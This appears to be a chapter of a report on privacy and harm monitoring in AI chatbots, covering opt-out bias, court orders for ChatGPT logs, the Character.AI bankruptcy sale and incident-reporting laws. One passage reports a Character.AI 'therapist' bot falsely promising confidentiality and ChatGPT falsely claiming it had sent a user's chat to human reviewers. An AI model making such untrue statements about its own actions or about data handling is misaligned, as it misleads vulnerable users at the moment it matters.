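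OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists its business, education and healthcare services among those it does not train on by default. Some business customers also rent a model under an agreement that OpenAI will never log inputs or outputs. This is good for privacy, but if a start-up builds a counselling chatbot under such an agreement and somebody later discovers a new kind of harm, OpenAI has no conversations to search. The start-up has them only if it kept its own logs.

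*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) followed up the leak about Project Lily, OpenAI's programme for improving its models using human readers. OpenAI anonymises the chats, but *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. Two users then sued, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

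### Notice, consent and understanding

OpenAI can reply that its policy tells users it shares data with service providers and uses chats to improve its models. This gives users notice, because anyone who looked could find the information. Consent also requires that users had a choice and made it. Users understand what they agreed to only if they could say roughly what will happen to their conversations.

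Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people why it is collecting their data, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. According to Constantin, the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty lies with the company that collects the data, so OpenAI could not leave it to its contractors.

Anthropic came closer to consent in 2025, when it required existing users who wanted to keep using Claude to choose by 8 October whether their chats could be used for training. Requiring an answer is better than setting a default that users may never find. But the question was about training, and someone who answered no may have assumed that nobody at the company would read their chats.

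A chatbot can also contradict its own company's notice. When two consumer groups tested a "therapist" character on Character.AI, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to a court filing by state attorneys general cited in Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake with Allan Brooks when it falsely claimed to have sent his conversation to human reviewers. In both cases, a correct privacy policy elsewhere would have been little help to a user who was told something untrue by the chatbot at the moment it mattered.

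Some evidence covers users' attitudes and, to a lesser extent, what they know. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts from the main Reddit forum on ChatGPT, from December 2022 to July 2024. They used a classifier to identify 30,240 posts about security or privacy, 1.2% of the total. Of these, 43.7% concerned what data companies collect and why, 22.5% how they use it, and 9.5% how long they keep it. Some users adjusted their settings or limited what they shared. Others thought the convenience was worth the risk, or had given up on privacy.

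People who post about privacy are probably better informed than most, but their worries can still rest on false beliefs. A builder could measure understanding by asking a random sample of users whether an employee can read their chat, whether deleting it removes it immediately, and whether the company might tell the police about a threat. If only a third answered correctly, the notice would have failed to inform users, even if it met legal requirements.

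### What refusal does to the data

Opt-outs matter most in the search for unforeseen harms. When OpenAI looked for unknown faults by tracking users' moods, it read only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. If vulnerable people opt out more often than others, such a search will include too few of them.

Let q be the group's share of users, a the proportion of the group that opts out, and b the proportion of everyone else that does. The group's share of the remaining data is

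q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)]

If a group makes up 1% of users, and 50% of its members opt out compared with 10% of other users, its share of the data falls from 1% to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.891), or about 0.56%, a drop of nearly half.

A builder that knows the two opt-out rates can correct for this by counting each remaining member of the group twice. This works if the members who stay resemble those who opt out, but they may not. Suppose the service has 100 million users, so the group has one million members. The chatbot harms 1% of the 500,000 who stay and 4% of the 500,000 who opt out, perhaps because people in deeper trouble are more secretive. It has harmed 25,000 people in total, but the data include 5,000 of them, and the correction raises the estimate only to 10,000. Collecting more data from those who stay wouldn't fix the underestimate.

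The builder will often not know the opt-out rates either, since it would first have to know who belongs to the group.

### Should users be able to refuse anyway?

People with the most to lose from exposure, such as the gay teenagers mentioned earlier, have the best reasons to refuse. There is also a practical reason to let users refuse, because otherwise they can leave, for instance by running a model on their own computers, and then nobody monitors their conversations for harm.

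However, each user who opts out leaves similar users less protected. If most people with eating disorders opt out, the builder may never notice that its chatbot gives them dangerous advice, and those who did not opt out will be harmed as a result.

A reasonable compromise is to let users refuse to have their conversations used for training or routinely read by people, while software still counts known harms and keeps only the totals. The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic already permit something like this, but a user who has switched off training could easily believe that all analysis has stopped. The companies should say plainly next to the setting that it hasn't. To look for unforeseen harms among people who refused, a builder could ask a random sample of them for permission to study a few conversations. Some would say no, so this would reduce the bias from leaving these people out but not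 eliminate it.

Users who fear that someone will read their chats or report them to the police could also change what they write, which would bias the data. Ali and colleagues show that some users say they hold back, but not how many do or what they leave out. If a news story about human reviewers led a fifth of suicidal users to stop mentioning their suicidal thoughts, the measured prevalence of those thoughts would fall by about 20%, and a builder might mistake the drop for progress.

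OpenAI is well placed to test for such an effect. In June 2025 it told users that it had to keep even the chats they deleted. It could check whether conversations about health, sex or suicide became rarer in the following weeks, and whether the same happened after the reports on Project Lily. News coverage and the time of year would complicate the comparison, but a large drop on both occasions would be hard to explain without such an effect.

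### The ChatGPT logs in court

A court ordered OpenAI to keep the deleted chats because The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing it for copyright infringement, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered consumer accounts and most companies using its models through the API, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or those with zero-retention agreements. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still held some of the chats from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open.

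According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the publishers also asked for 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed instead to search the sample and release only the chats that involved the publishers' works. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

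Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was drawn at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business customers. The court accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties may use the logs. It also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily.

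If OpenAI had drawn its sample of 20 million chats from 20 billion, each chat would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a person with 700 chats would have had about an even chance of appearing at least once. Tamkin and colleagues found identifying details in about 10% of ordinary Claude conversations. At that rate, about two million of the sampled chats would contain such details. Software that cleaned 99% of those would still leave about 20,000 in which only the restrictions on use protected the people identified.

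In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting conversation logs. Once a lawsuit has begun, deleting a chat may protect a user but also destroy evidence, so a builder that wants to limit this risk has to decide before anyone sues what it will delete.

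### The sale of Character.AI

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. A federal official who oversees bankruptcies and the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one.

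Character.AI's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set for handling user data, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit its use of the data.

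By late November, 42 attorneys general had objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), there are more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Character.AI had told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

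The package also contained the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Monitoring which users are in danger creates a list of vulnerable people, which a buyer could use to choose whom to target. There is no sign that this buyer intends to, but a builder can prevent such use only by deleting the scores when it no longer needs them.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says that chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and histories, and that this is not a sale to a data buyer. The deal no longer includes under-18s' accounts or data. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

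Leaving out minors is an improvement, but a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still be included. The attorneys general had also objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, and the announcement doesn't specify what happens to those chats if the user has since turned 18. The exclusion also makes monitoring harder, because the new owner will have no history to use in studying how the platform affected teenagers.

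Users of other chatbots face a similar possibility. OpenAI's policy states that the company may transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy or reorganisation.

### Which duties reach an ordinary chatbot

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on AI, but its strictest monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot for general conversation usually does not count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

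The models behind the largest chatbots come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceed.

| Law | Whom it covers | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Does the public see the result? |
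|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Selling or deploying the system, which requires continuous monitoring | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death | No requirement |
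| GDPR | Almost anyone handling personal data in the EU | A data breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours | The people affected learn of it if the risk is high |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly report on crisis referrals | Yearly from July 2027 | Yes, a state office posts the data |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only a yearly anonymised summary |
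| New York, companion law | Operators of AI companions | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | The chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service | No reporting duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No requirement |

The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline and revenue threshold come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Both companion-chatbot laws also require disclosures to users. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a clear notice if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors.

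*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that EU incident reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. The EU rules also require monitoring without specifying how to analyse the results. A builder could therefore comply while using a method that misses every harm to a small group.

The GDPR's 72-hour reporting rule covers data leaks, so it doesn't apply when a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medicine. The regulation can also make monitoring harder because it gives health data special protection. A builder usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground before it sorts users by, say, signs of schizophrenia.

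Article 55 leaves another gap because its duty to report falls on the model's maker, which may not have the users' conversations. For example, if a small company runs a companion chatbot on another firm's model with zero retention, only the small company has them.

### Why most of these harms are not "serious incidents"

If a chatbot gave dieting tips to 5,000 users with eating disorders and ten of them were hospitalized, California's SB 53 would not require a report. The law defines "catastrophic" risks as those involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon. Even 60 deaths would not qualify if each resulted from a separate conversation.

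The EU definition is broader and includes any incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to a person's health, so each of the ten hospital stays could count. But the company would have to learn of the stays and connect them with its chatbot. Article 73 makes reporting depend on a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That link is hard to establish, because eating disorders also put people in hospital when no chatbot is involved, and the logs rarely show what happened after a conversation ended. The other 4,990 users, whose illness may have got worse, would not appear in any report.

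Incident-reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for harm. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't, so it will appear more dangerous. Article 72 of the EU AI Act reduces this problem for high-risk systems by requiring monitoring, but no equally specific rule applies to most chatbots.

SB 243 comes closest to a law about harm to small groups, since it deals with suicidal users and makes the figures public. Its coverage of general assistants such as ChatGPT is debatable, because it defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs. It also requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, which is a poor measure of harm. The operator of a chatbot that misses every hint of suicide will report a low number, which a reader could take as good news. If ChatGPT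 named fewer hotlines in live use, as it did in the tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the referral count would fall while the danger grew.

### Public transparency reports

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for fuller disclosure. They want chatbot companies to publish figures on harmful content, as social media companies routinely do. Companies would define each kind of harm, explain how they detect it, report how often it occurs, and assess how well their safeguards work. Narayanan and Kapoor think chatbots need such reports more than social media does, since outsiders can at least look at public posts on social media.

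They expect companies to object that experts in medicine, law and many languages are expensive, and reply that companies already push the costs of AI onto others. They also expect companies to object that bad figures could damage their reputation or bring lawsuits, and reply that the figures are meant to expose poor performance. The last objection they expect is that usage data would help competitors, and they argue that some help would be welcome because the market is too concentrated.

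The legal objection deserves more weight, because a company that fears being sued over its own figures may stop collecting them. A law could limit this by making the measurement compulsory, or by protecting companies from liability based only on an honest report. The protection should not cover a company that found a serious harm and did nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that reports are affordable because companies need to analyse only a small sample. A small random sample is enough for common harms but would usually miss rare ones, so companies would also have to take targeted samples of the groups most at risk. They would have to give some of the smallest figures only to a regulator, because publishing them could expose individuals.

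Every figure should also come with its unit, its denominator, the classifier's estimated recall and the share of users who opted out. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 lacked most of this. A finding of zero should come with an upper limit on the true rate. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 10,000 random conversations could still mean up to 30,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.
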